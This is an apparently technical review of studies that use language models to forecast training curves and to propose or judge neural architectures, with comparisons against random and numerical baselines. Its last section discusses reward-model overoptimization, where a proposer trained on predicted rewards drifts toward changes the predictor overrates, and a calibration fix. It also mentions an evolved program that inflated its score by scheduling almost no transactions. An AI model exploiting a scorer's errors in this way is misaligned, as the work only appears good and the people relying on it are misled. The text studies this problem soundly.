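*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can forecast the rest of a run. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs of language models: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that individual users had shared on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, the configuration (such as the learning rate and model size), a description and parts of the code. It predicts the curve's value at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the run.

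Losses and rewards have different scales, so Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value. For a run *r*, they divide the forecast's mean absolute error by the error of that simple forecast:

$$\rho(r) = \frac{\text{MAE}(r)}{\text{MAE}_0(r)}$$

They take the geometric mean of these ratios within each group of runs from the same stage and source, and then across the groups. The skill score is 1 minus the result. With *K* groups, and *n*<sub>j</sub> runs in group *j*, this is

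$$S = 1 - \left(\prod_{j=1}^{K} R_j\right)^{1/K}, \qquad R_j = \left(\prod_{r \text{ in group } j} \rho(r)\right)^{1/n_j}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything worse is negative.

In one pretraining run, the loss of a tiny one-layer model fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first 20% of training. Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98, and the actual value was 5.14. Its average error over the eight predicted points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value, so its skill on this run was 1 − 0.045/1.24, or 0.96. When it was given only the loss curve, its average error was 0.58 and its skill was 0.53.

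The table shows overall results for Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the best curve-fitting method.

| Forecaster | Losses | Rewards | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The best curve fitter for losses was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves. It had no information about the experiment beyond the visible part of the curve, yet it removed 62% of the simple forecast's error, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The language models had a clearer advantage when less of the run was visible. On a smaller set of runs, with only the first 10% visible, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54, while LC-PFN had 0.18.

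Reward curves in reinforcement learning are noisy, so a fitted curve predicts them little better than the last observed value does. Opus 5 did much better, partly because it could use the run's description and code. Without them, its skill on rewards fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast fine-tuning losses well, with a skill of 0.65, but its skill on rewards was −0.15.

All methods did much worse on the community runs, whose logs typically had 7 points in each 2% of training, compared with 59 in the curated runs. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the curated logs to match and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve, fitted with hindsight, lost almost as much accuracy as it does on the community runs. The sparse, noisy logs therefore probably explain most of the drop.

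No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. When a failure was only 2% of the training budget away, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a more realistic test that allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of failures. A threshold on one logged quantity did better, but the researchers had used that same quantity to identify 38 of the 100 failures.

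### Past runs helped more than tools

Adding similar past runs to the prompt made forecasts more accurate. For each question, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database, leaving out runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that vary a few settings). With 1,726 runs in the database, the added curves cut the error on loss curves by 39%. With only 17 runs, they cut it by 10%, which could have been due to chance. The reduction was probably smaller because the database rarely contained a close match.

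This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that past records improve predictions made before a run starts. But using them did not require a language model. FT-PFN, a small numerical forecaster, had a skill of 0.82 when given the same three runs, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools made little difference to the predictions. Zhao and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents that could open files, run Python and, in one version, search papers and code. The agents fitted curves and read code much as a researcher would, at roughly 2 to 18 times the cost of a single answer. Opus 5 gained 0.09 to 0.11 in skill on fine-tuning and little elsewhere, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve.

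Training a model on past runs also worked for predicting losses. A 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 918 logged runs in about an hour on one GPU, had a skill of 0.69 on pretraining and 0.61 on fine-tuning, matching Opus 5. A 9-billion-parameter version trained on 8,727 runs reached 0.73 and 0.71, matching the best language model on each. On rewards, both models did worse than repeating the last value, and training the larger one on more runs made its predictions worse.

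Many of the 918 training runs were related to a test run, so a separate test on 129 later runs from new owners is better evidence. On that test, the small model had a skill of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but an ordinary ensemble of decision trees reached 0.76. A laboratory with good logs could therefore forecast the losses of its runs using little compute and no language model.

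### Pairs that differ by one described change

Language models should have the greatest advantage when the curve does not yet contain the information needed to predict the result. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, for 500 steps each. In half the runs, the code froze the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) from step 150. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps, before the freeze.

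The researchers then asked both models to predict which of two runs would end with the lower loss. Among the pairs that differed only in the freezing, 36 had final losses far enough apart to score. Both models ordered all 36 correctly when given a description of the change. When they saw only the curves and settings, they were right 43% to 44% of the time, compared with 46% for picking whichever run was ahead at that point.

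Freezing the embeddings made the loss worse in every pair, so, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a rule that any described change is harmful would also get all 36 right. They therefore trained another 72 runs. In some, they froze the embeddings early and released them at step 150, which reduced the final loss. Of 36 new pairs, half had a harmful change and half a helpful one, so giving the same answer every time would get 18 right. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 right and Opus 5 got 35.

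The models' predictions therefore did reflect which way the change would work. But all the pairs involved the same mechanism, and the effects were large. Freezing raised the loss by about 0.1 to 0.16 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss), while the standard deviation between repeated runs was about 0.01. The helpful change also only removed a handicap. Zhao and colleagues had first tried eight other changes to find a real improvement, but none reduced the loss enough. An architecture search has to find such improvements, and this test does not show whether a language model could recognise a small or unfamiliar one.

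### Choosing which runs to continue

Zhao and colleagues also replayed old sweeps to see how much training a forecast could save. If a sweep has *n* runs of equal cost, and the researcher stops them all at 20% and continues only *m*, the share of the full budget spent is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

With 16 runs, continuing one takes 25% of the budget and continuing four takes 40%, so a forecaster saves compute if it can find a good run while continuing fewer.

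The target was an average regret of at most 1% of the difference between a sweep's best and worst final results. On six pretraining sweeps from the Marin project, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the target by continuing one run per sweep, while choosing the current leaders required continuing a quarter of the runs. This reduced the training budget by 33.5%. On four sweeps from another project, DCLM, choosing the leaders required continuing half of the runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the budget by 42.6%. It did not reduce the budget for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

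These savings depend on the target chosen. With one run per Marin sweep, the regret was 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% for choosing the leader. If the target had been 5%, one run would have been enough for both methods, so there would have been no saving. In 533 comparisons across all types of training, a language model and the simple rule each kept a quarter of the runs. The language model's choice was better in 26, equally good in 366 and worse in 141. No forecaster was significantly better than the simple rule in any group of sweeps.

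A higher skill score did not guarantee better choices either. On the Marin sweeps, Opus 5 had a skill of 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.75, but Opus 5's regret with one run per sweep was 19.3%. Like mean absolute error, skill measures how close forecasts are to the real values, not how well they rank the runs.

Asking for a direct comparison between two runs gave better results than comparing separate forecasts. The next table shows each method's regret when choosing one run, averaged over 24 pretraining and fine-tuning sweeps and over decisions at 6%, 10% and 20% of training.

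| Method | Regret (share of the sweep's range) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, separate forecasts | 9.3% |
| Current leader | 5.0% |
| LC-PFN | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct comparison | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct comparison | 2.7% |

Neither language model's improvement over picking the current leader was statistically significant, and LC-PFN did about as well without a description of the experiment. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) also supports numerical methods. In its tuning sweeps for language models, picking the current leader worked well very early in training, but for most of training it worked less well than picking the run with the best extrapolated loss.

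Forecasts may be more useful for deciding which research problem should get more compute. Zhao and colleagues applied the same test to research agents, using the best score an agent had reached so far as the learning curve. For a single agent's run, no method beat repeating the last value. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first 20% of every run on a task, its ranking of tasks by how much improvement was still to come correlated with the actual ranking at a rho of 0.72, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline.

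### AutoBCI: forecasts for an architecture search

*AutoBCI* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested early forecasts on architectures that language models had designed. The networks use EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, taken at the scalp, to recognise emotions, imagined movements and stages of sleep. Six language models each ran a search with six rounds of eight candidates, and every candidate trained for 40 epochs on each task. The best architecture, from Claude Opus 5.5, had an average test accuracy of 64.16%, compared with 63.87% for the strongest existing model.

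After the searches, each language model predicted the best validation accuracy that each of its own candidates would reach within 40 epochs. It based these predictions on the candidates' code, the training settings and the first ten epochs. The average error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.20 for a baseline that used the best score so far.

That baseline never overestimates a candidate, because the best score in 40 epochs cannot be lower than the best in the first ten. A constant correction would therefore have reduced its error, as with the supernets, which makes the uncorrected baseline easy to beat on error. The language models' advantage over it also varied. Opus 5.5 cut the error from 3.27 to 0.79 points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased it from 1.97 to 3.63. After 16 epochs, the baseline had the lower average error.

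Jiang and colleagues then calculated the effect of continuing to train only the candidates with the best forecasts in each round. Training eight candidates for ten epochs and three of them for another 30 takes 170 epochs per task instead of 320. Some rounds had fewer than eight working candidates, so the actual saving would have been 44.9%. The three chosen candidates included the round's winner in 91.7% of rounds, compared with about 40% for a random choice. Continuing only two would have saved 54.9% and kept the winner in 83.3% of rounds. At the listed prices, the 36 forecasting calls cost at most about $7 in total.

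To prevent leaks, the researchers ran the forecasting model in a new session without tools and left the names of candidates and datasets, code comments, and all later results out of the prompt. They also checked whether models were only good at judging their own designs. Three other models forecast how the candidates designed by Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 would perform. Their top two choices for each task included the winner 72.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the models that had designed the candidates.

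The more important control is a simple baseline that ranks candidates by their best score so far. When Jiang and colleagues kept two candidates per round, this baseline retained more overall winners than the language models' forecasts did. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from early stopping itself. The saving is also hypothetical, since the searches had already trained every candidate in full. In a live search, discarding a candidate would remove any better designs that might have developed from it.

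*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to stop runs during a live search, although the search was for reinforcement learning settings, not architectures. Every 15 minutes, the model compared the current run's curves with those of the best completed run and decided whether to continue. It stopped 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of GPU use. On one task, the search without early stopping reached a final accuracy of 82.8%, compared with 82.2% with early stopping, but was only 0.29 times as compute-efficient. Fang and colleagues compared the language model only with no early stopping, so a simple numerical rule might have saved just as much.

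## Search experiments with a language model in the loop

In the previous tests, language models judged designs and training runs that already existed. In most search systems, they propose the candidates instead, and the scores still come from training, a supernet or a table of known results. Several of these systems have found very good architectures within a few hundred evaluations. Fewer studies show how much the language model contributed, since that requires comparing the system with random choices or a conventional search that uses the same amount of compute.

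### The steps of a search loop

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Describe the task to the language model, including the measure of quality, any limit on size or speed, and either the permitted design choices or a network to start from.
2. Have it propose one or more candidates.
3. Check that each candidate runs and keeps within the limits.
4. Score each working candidate with a cheap test, such as a short training run.
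5. Add the candidates and their scores to a record, part of which goes into the next prompt.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the scores stop improving.
7. Train a few of the best candidates in full and choose the winner on validation data.

The language model is used mainly at step 2, and nearly all the training happens at steps 4 and 7. The hybrid search with a distilled GPT-4 predictor was unusual because it used the language model's predictions at step 4. Large autonomous systems such as ASI-Arch run a similar loop with many more candidates.

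### GENIUS and CoLLM-NAS: choosing from a fixed list

*Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduced GENIUS, one of the first of these loops. GPT-4 reads a description of the search space and proposes an architecture. It then receives the architecture's measured accuracy and tries to improve on it, for ten rounds.

One test used a table of 6,561 networks with eight layers and three options per layer. In six runs, the best network that GPT-4 found ranked between 8th and 61st. The best of ten random draws would rank about 600th on average, and it would take more than 100 draws to reach an average of 61st. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT-4's ten proposals did about as well as 500 random ones. But both tables were public before GPT-4's release, so it may have learned some of the results. The 6,561-network table also has no limit on network size, so always choosing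 the largest blocks might have done well too.

ImageNet had no such table, so the researchers trained each of GPT-4's ten candidates for 20 epochs. The whole search took 5.6 GPU-days. After full training, the winner reached 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier network of similar size. GPT-4 often exceeded the limit on computation, even though the prompt listed how much computation every operation required. The researchers had to add an inner loop at step 3 that measured the actual amount and reported it to GPT-4. They did not compare these ten candidates with ten random ones.

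*CoLLM-NAS* splits step 2 between two language models. The Navigator uses the results so far to write a strategy, and the Generator turns it into specific architectures. In one ImageNet search, the Navigator identified that networks with a single 7×7 filter in the last stage reached about 77.9% accuracy, and its strategy was to keep that feature.

The Coordinator, a component separate from the two language models, evaluates the candidates and returns the results. On NAS-Bench-201 it can look up the scores. The larger search spaces come from methods that already have a trained supernet, so it can score those candidates with weights inherited from the supernet. The language models therefore replace the search strategy but don't change how candidates are evaluated. With 100 evaluations, the system averaged 73.44% accuracy on CIFAR-100, close to NAS-Bench-201's maximum of 73.51%. Random search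 averaged 71.04% with 500 evaluations.

In a small test from the same study, a language model ranked ten NAS-Bench-201 architectures by CIFAR-10 accuracy without any scores in the prompt. It got 43 of the 45 pairs right, for a tau of 0.91. The test was easy, since the accuracies ranged from 10% to 94%. Ranking the same ten by parameter count gives a tau of 0.80.

### Writing code with a memory of failures

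In *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), the language model writes each network as a complete PyTorch program instead of choosing from a list of options. In a second role, the same model diagnoses the latest result and suggests the next change. For this it is given only the last five attempts, which stops the prompt from growing. Each attempt is recorded as a problem, a suggested change and an outcome. If a program crashes, the error message replaces the accuracy, so the model can learn from failures too.

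At step 4, each working network trains for one epoch. A search of 2,000 rounds took about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card, or 32 seconds per round. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for two small language models.

| Language model | Programs that ran | First working network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 76% | 28.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 50.0% | 71.5% |

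The first working network is a weak baseline, because the best of several hundred attempts will almost always beat it, even if the language model learns nothing. Later networks tended to be more accurate, which is better evidence of learning. The rho between round number and accuracy was 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.56 for Qwen2.5. On CIFAR-100, though, Qwen2.5's rho was only 0.04, and its best network beat its first by less than three points.

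Gu and colleagues also removed the memory, and the search stopped making steady progress. One network in that version still reached about 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They discount this result because the search soon lost the improvement, but a program can keep a chance improvement simply by saving its best network.

They also left out step 7, so the winning networks may just be fast learners.

### LLMasTool: editing a tree

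*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* describes LLMasTool, which leaves much less of the search to the language model. It represents a network as a tree, with the whole network at the top, its modules below, and individual settings such as filter sizes as the leaves. A rule-based program collected 1,422 modules from PyTorch and three image libraries. The search can change a setting, swap, insert or delete a module, combine several modules into a new one, or repeat a kind of edit that worked before.

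At step 2, an algorithm chooses the kind of edit and how much freedom to give a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Depending on that choice, the algorithm may also pick the place and the module. Qwen3-8B makes the remaining choices.

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options with repeating successful ones. For each kind of edit *o*, it counts the successes *s*, where the new network beat the one it came from, and the failures *f*. It then draws a possible success rate

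$$\theta_o \sim \text{Beta}(1 + s_o,\ 1 + f_o)$$

and chooses the kind of edit with the highest draw. An edit with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins even if its record is poor. Half the time, the algorithm ignores the counts and chooses at random.

In the main tests, each candidate trained for the full 200 epochs, which took 60 to 150 minutes, compared with about a minute for the language model. With 100 candidates, LLMasTool averaged 76.52% accuracy on CIFAR-100 over three runs, three points above the best architecture in NAS-Bench-201 under the same size limits and training settings. However, LLMasTool could use hundreds of modules that the benchmark doesn't contain, so the gain may come from a better search space as much as from a better search.

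The researchers also compared the language model's choices with random ones. They allowed only module swaps and measured accuracy after one epoch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The starting network scored 24.21%.

| Where to swap | Which module to use | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language model, from 8 random options | 29.98% |
| Random | Language model, from 8 random options | 34.34% |
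| Random | Random | 35.58% |

Results improved as the language model made fewer of the decisions. Using a bigger language model didn't help either. The full system reached 41.26% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 39.97% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The researchers attribute this to language models returning repeatedly to familiar designs, so that the search soon gets stuck.

These searches are noisy, so small differences mean little. Changing only the share of random choices in the Thompson sampling moved the best accuracy between 34.7% and 40.8%, with no clear trend. One-epoch training is also unusual, so a language model's knowledge of what works in normal training could mislead it. But with 100 epochs, tree edits still beat free code writing, 81.0% to 75.0%. The study didn't test a version without a language model, so it doesn't show whether the remaining choices, such as the settings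 of a new module, needed one.

### AgentNAS: building the search space

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* provides the best evidence on how to divide the work between a language model and conventional search, because its three-phase system, AgentNAS, keeps the two separate.

In the first phase, the language model runs a whole search loop. An agent called the Planner can inspect the data, propose up to eight architectures at once, or stop. Each proposal includes a training recipe, with settings such as the optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs. Another agent writes the code. Every candidate then trains for 30% of its planned epochs, with a limit of one hour. After at most 160 candidates, the program trains the eight best in full. The one with the best validation score becomes the seed.

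In the second phase, the language model turns the seed into a search space. It keeps most of the seed's structure but replaces parts of it with up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. Some slots sit between the modules and are empty by default, so the search can add an operation there. One more slot scales the learning rate. Twenty slots with eight options each give 8<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, possible architectures. An early version with a slot for every operation had up to 10<sup>90</sup>, far too many to search.

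The third phase uses no language model. Regularised evolution tries up to 160 combinations of modules, with the same short training as before, and the program again trains the best eight in full.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AgentNAS had a lower error than all the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. The tasks included recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, modelling fluid flow and predicting the results of chess games. The seed alone beat the baselines on ten tasks, so most of the success came from the first phase. Memorised results probably don't explain this success, because the prompts for seven of the tasks hid what the data were, and the language model identified the subject only for chess.

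AgentNAS trains every candidate separately, which took about 3,400 GPU-hours on the ten tasks from one benchmark. GAEA DARTS, a supernet method, took about 320 GPU-hours on a faster GPU. AgentNAS had the lower error on nine of the ten tasks.

### Quick gains, then a plateau

A language model can draw on many known designs, but it doesn't test combinations of details systematically. The researchers therefore expected its proposals to improve quickly and then level off. They tested this with three Claude models on six tasks. After the first 160 evaluations, one version of the search continued with more language-model proposals as long as they helped, up to 480 in total. The other switched to the slots and evolution for 160 evaluations. At the same total number of evaluations, switching gave a better result in several of the 18 task-model combinations.

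They also repeated the full pipeline with ten random seeds, using Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the average test error before and after the evolutionary phase, with the p-value for an improvement. Spherical is a set of distorted photographs, CIFARTile consists of images tiled together, and Language is a text classification task.

| Task | Language model only | After evolution | p |
|---|---|---|---|
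| Spherical | 47.42% | 45.21% | 0.014 |
| CIFARTile | 10.34% | 9.09% | 0.042 |
| Chess results | 36.59% | 34.59% | 0.005 |
| Hand gestures | 8.10% | 8.21% | 0.633 |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.839 |
| Language | 1.64% | 2.10% | 0.862 |

Evolution helped on three tasks. With a strict correction for running six tests, only the chess result would remain significant. The second column also uses up to 320 evaluations and the first up to 160, so this test cannot show that evolution was a better use of the extra evaluations than more proposals would have been. But the researchers excluded the seed from the final choice, whereas a user would keep it whenever it had the better validation score, which would prevent some of the losses.

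It would not prevent all of them. For hand gestures and Language, evolution improved the typical validation error but not the test error. A search that compares hundreds of candidates on the same validation data will eventually pick some that scored well on those data only by chance.

Whether evolution helps also depends on which modules the language model generates for the slots. For fluid flow, all of Sonnet 4.6's modules shared one central operation with the seed, so evolution had little variety to select from. Claude Opus 4.6 included a lighter alternative, and evolution selected it and improved on the seed.

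### Architecture or training recipe?

Because the Planner chooses a training recipe along with each architecture, a good result might come mostly from better training. The researchers ran two controls to check this. In the first, they fixed the architecture to the language model's first proposal and let the model tune only the recipe for 160 evaluations. On CIFARTile, this reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing both architecture and recipe reduced it to 11.2%. Changing both was far better on five of the six tasks. The exception was Language, where the first architecture already had a lower test error than the seed.

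In the second control, they retrained the final architectures with the fixed recipe from an earlier evolutionary search of the einspace search space. The next table compares test errors.

| Task | einspace | AgentNAS architecture, einspace recipe | AgentNAS architecture, own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.37% | 58.83% | 38.71% |
| CIFARTile | 37.24% | 17.99% | 8.48% |
| Chess results | 38.14% | 30.79% | 31.39% |
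| Hand gestures | 6.37% | 8.50% | 8.04% |
| Fluid flow | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Language | 2.08% | 1.81% | 0.49% |

The architecture accounts for all of AgentNAS's gain over einspace on chess, about two thirds on CIFARTile, about a quarter on Spherical and about a sixth on Language. On fluid flow, the whole advantage came from the training recipe, which used 1,000 epochs instead of 200. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* concludes that the architecture accounts for much of the gain, but that is true only for chess and CIFARTile. The control may be slightly unfair to AgentNAS, since its architectures did well in a search that used a different recipe. Even so, readers comparing published search methods can easily mistake the effect of longer training for the effect of a better architecture.

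### Results with five language models

Besides Sonnet 4.6, the researchers tried Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6, a smaller model with downloadable weights. The first phase worked with all five. The test errors below, from before and after evolution, are for the three models they compared in most detail.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.03 → 44.79% | 42.24 → 42.63% | 45.08 → 38.71% |
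| CIFARTile | 11.77 → 9.56% | 11.11 → 23.34% | 11.20 → 8.48% |
| Chess results | 37.54 → 36.08% | 38.01 → 33.85% | 33.84 → 31.39% |
| Hand gestures | 7.74 → 7.74% | 8.80 → 10.17% | 8.35 → 8.04% |
| Fluid flow | 0.004 → 0.006 | 0.009 → 0.010 | 0.005 → 0.006 |
| Language | 2.20 → 2.44% | 2.44 → 52.88% | 0.85 → 0.49% |

Qwen3.6 found the best seeds for Spherical and CIFARTile. However, each figure comes from one run, and Sonnet 4.6's results on Spherical had a standard deviation of four points over the ten seeds, so the differences between the seeds on that task are not evidence that one model designs better than another.

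The failures in the second phase are much larger than this noise. On Language and CIFARTile, Qwen3.6 filled some slots with defective modules, and evolution ended with networks far worse than the seed. Similarly, on fluid flow, the search spaces Haiku 4.5 built from its later seed repeatedly failed the check. Writing one good network seems to be easier than writing dozens of modules that all work together.

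### What a fair comparison needs

The most basic control is random search in the same space. AgentNAS ran this control for its third phase, and random search did better than evolution on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three. Evolution therefore added little over random choice, and the results are mostly due to the search space. On CIFARTile and chess, random search ended within half a point of the seed it started from.

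When a language model writes code freely, there is no obvious way to draw a random candidate. A useful alternative is to ask the same language model repeatedly for new designs without showing it any results. If the loop does no better than this, the feedback isn't helping.

Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *EvoTreeNAD*. Their system keeps every network in a family tree, scores each branch by the average of its best members, and asks the language model for a variant of a network on the most promising branch. It also keeps weaker branches, so it can return to them later. They compared this system with repeated independent proposals and with a greedy search that always continued from the best new network. They ran each method three times on CIFAR-10 for 100 iterations, then fully trained three finalists from each run.

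| Method | Average accuracy | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 96.71% | 96.59–96.94% |
| Greedy search | 96.77% | 96.34–97.06% |
| EvoTreeNAD | 97.25% | 97.11–97.39% |

Even the worst run of EvoTreeNAD beat the best run of the other methods. Greedy search was hardly better than independent proposals, so feedback alone was not enough, and the way the search used it mattered. The difference of about half a point also shows how much of the result came from the language model's existing knowledge.

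However, searches with the same number of iterations can use different numbers of tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 logged searches on five problems in computer systems and mathematics. On average, a proposal in an evolutionary search used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt includes earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolutionary search's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it was 23% to 28%.

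Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, according to the paper's table, a smaller change than its title suggests. Checking the winning programs had a larger effect. One program had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. After Oved and colleagues excluded such cases, evolution's advantage on that task was 2% to 4%.

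Tokens matter even less in most architecture searches, where training is the main expense. The 17 main runs of AgentNAS cost $988, of which $220 went to the language model. Spending that $220 on GPUs instead would have bought only 29% more GPU time, so it is more important to equalise GPU time than tokens. Giving each method the same number of candidates doesn't do this well, since a large network can take many times longer to train than a small one. In the feedback-memory search, where a whole round takes half a minute, the language model's share of the cost is probably much larger, and a fair test would have to count both tokens and GPU time.

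Repeated runs are also necessary. AgentNAS had a headline error of 38.71% on Spherical, but its average over ten seeds was 45.21%. The best published baseline had an error of 48.23%, so its average advantage was about three points rather than nearly ten. The next table shows which controls each study includes.

| System | Random or no-feedback control | Budget held equal | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
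| GENIUS | Random draws, on small benchmarks only | Evaluations | 3 to 5 on most benchmarks |
| Feedback memory | Search without the memory, for one language model | – | None reported |
| LLMasTool | Random choices, for one kind of edit | Candidates | 3 in the main test |
| EvoTreeNAD | Independent proposals | Iterations | 3 per method |
| AgentNAS | Random search, in the third phase only | Evaluations | 10 on six tasks |

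None of these studies held both tokens and GPU time equal. AgentNAS has the most repetitions, but they don't include the comparison most important to its main claim, which is between evolution and further language-model proposals using the same resources.

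## Experiments in which a search optimises against the predictor

Most of the searches described so far chose which candidates to keep by training them or by looking up real results in a table. Using a predictor instead could take far less compute, and Wang and colleagues found that language models given past records rank a fixed set of experiments well. But a search keeps producing new candidates similar to those with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because the predictor was wrong. In the most detailed experiment on this, a language model's rankings became worse than chance during the search unless the researchers kept actually running some of the top-rated candidates.

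### Why top-rated candidates disappoint

Suppose that a predicted gain *ĝ* is the true gain *g* plus an independent error ε, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0. The expected true gain for a given prediction is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \hat g] = \hat g \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)},$$

a special case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the errors vary as much as the true gains, the fraction is one half, so a candidate with a predicted gain of 3 has an expected true gain of 1.5. The predictor's errors average zero over all candidates, but a candidate with a very high prediction has usually had a favourable error as well as a real advantage. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing wings, calls this the optimizer's curse, a name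 from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

The gap between predicted and true gain grows with the number of candidates. If gains and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted gain among 16 candidates averages 2.5, while that candidate's true gain averages 1.25. Among 1,000 candidates, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The true gain still rises, so with errors of this kind it is still right to choose the top-rated candidate, although the search gains less on average than predicted.

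A predictor does more harm if it overrates one particular kind of candidate. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) give an example in which a single error is enough. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. A predictor scores every candidate exactly right except for one with a value of 0, which it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, yet it ranks that worthless candidate first.

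Gao and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the score from a reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is. They used a larger reward model's score as the true score, so they could measure it throughout training. The true score rose and then fell. As they point out, independent noise alone could not have caused the fall, because under the formula above, the true gain rises with the predicted gain.

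An accuracy test on random candidates can easily miss such errors. Ma and Zhao trained predictors on architectures from the worse half of NAS-Bench-201 and had each predictor choose from groups of 100 random architectures. The rank correlation between a predictor's R² and the quality of its choices was only 0.33. A better test was to look up how often a new random architecture beat the predictor's choice. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with regret, or 0.80 when estimated from only 120 checks.

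### LM2LM: learning from predicted results

LM2LM, a method by Lin and colleagues, uses predicted results to train a language model to propose better experiments. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small language model's training setup and up to eight past experiments, then proposes a change to the architecture, the training objective or the optimizer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts how much the change will reduce the loss. The predictor's weights stay frozen, but its prompt contains records of real experiments. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for any proposal the researchers decide to run.

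The proposer learns by reinforcement learning. With 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and eight proposals per situation, this requires evaluating 25,600 proposals. Training a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours on B200 processors. Training a model of this size for every proposal would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. Most of the actual experiments were smaller, and at their average of about 14 GPU-hours, the total would still be about $5 million.

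LM2LM therefore turns each predicted gain into a reward:

$$r = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau},\ -6,\ 6\right)$$

The scale τ is either the variation between repeated runs of the task's standard recipe or the spread of recent predictions, whichever is larger. Dividing by τ makes tasks comparable, and the limits of −6 and 6 keep a few extreme predictions from dominating. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment scores below every valid proposal in its group, and one that cannot work as code gets −6. Unusual types of change get a small bonus so that the proposer does not keep suggesting the same ones.

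Each update makes a proposal more likely if its reward is above the average for its group of eight, and less likely if it is below, so the predictor mainly needs to rank the eight proposals correctly.

The danger is visible when the real objective is split into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\bar g]}_{\text{real gain}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r]}_{\text{predicted gain}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\bar g - r]}_{\text{bias}}$$

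Here *ḡ* is the real gain on the same scale as the reward, and the averages are over the current proposer's proposals. Training increases the predicted gain but uses no information about the bias. If the proposer moves towards changes that the predictor overrates, the bias becomes more negative and can cancel that increase, even though the predictor has not changed.

To limit this, Lin and colleagues added what they call on-policy calibration:

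1. Run 100 varied experiments for real and put their results in the predictor's prompt.
2. Train the proposer on predicted rewards for several updates.
3. Run about 30 of the current proposer's highest-rated proposals for real, spread across tasks.
4. Add the results to the predictor's prompt, whether good or bad, and return to step 2.

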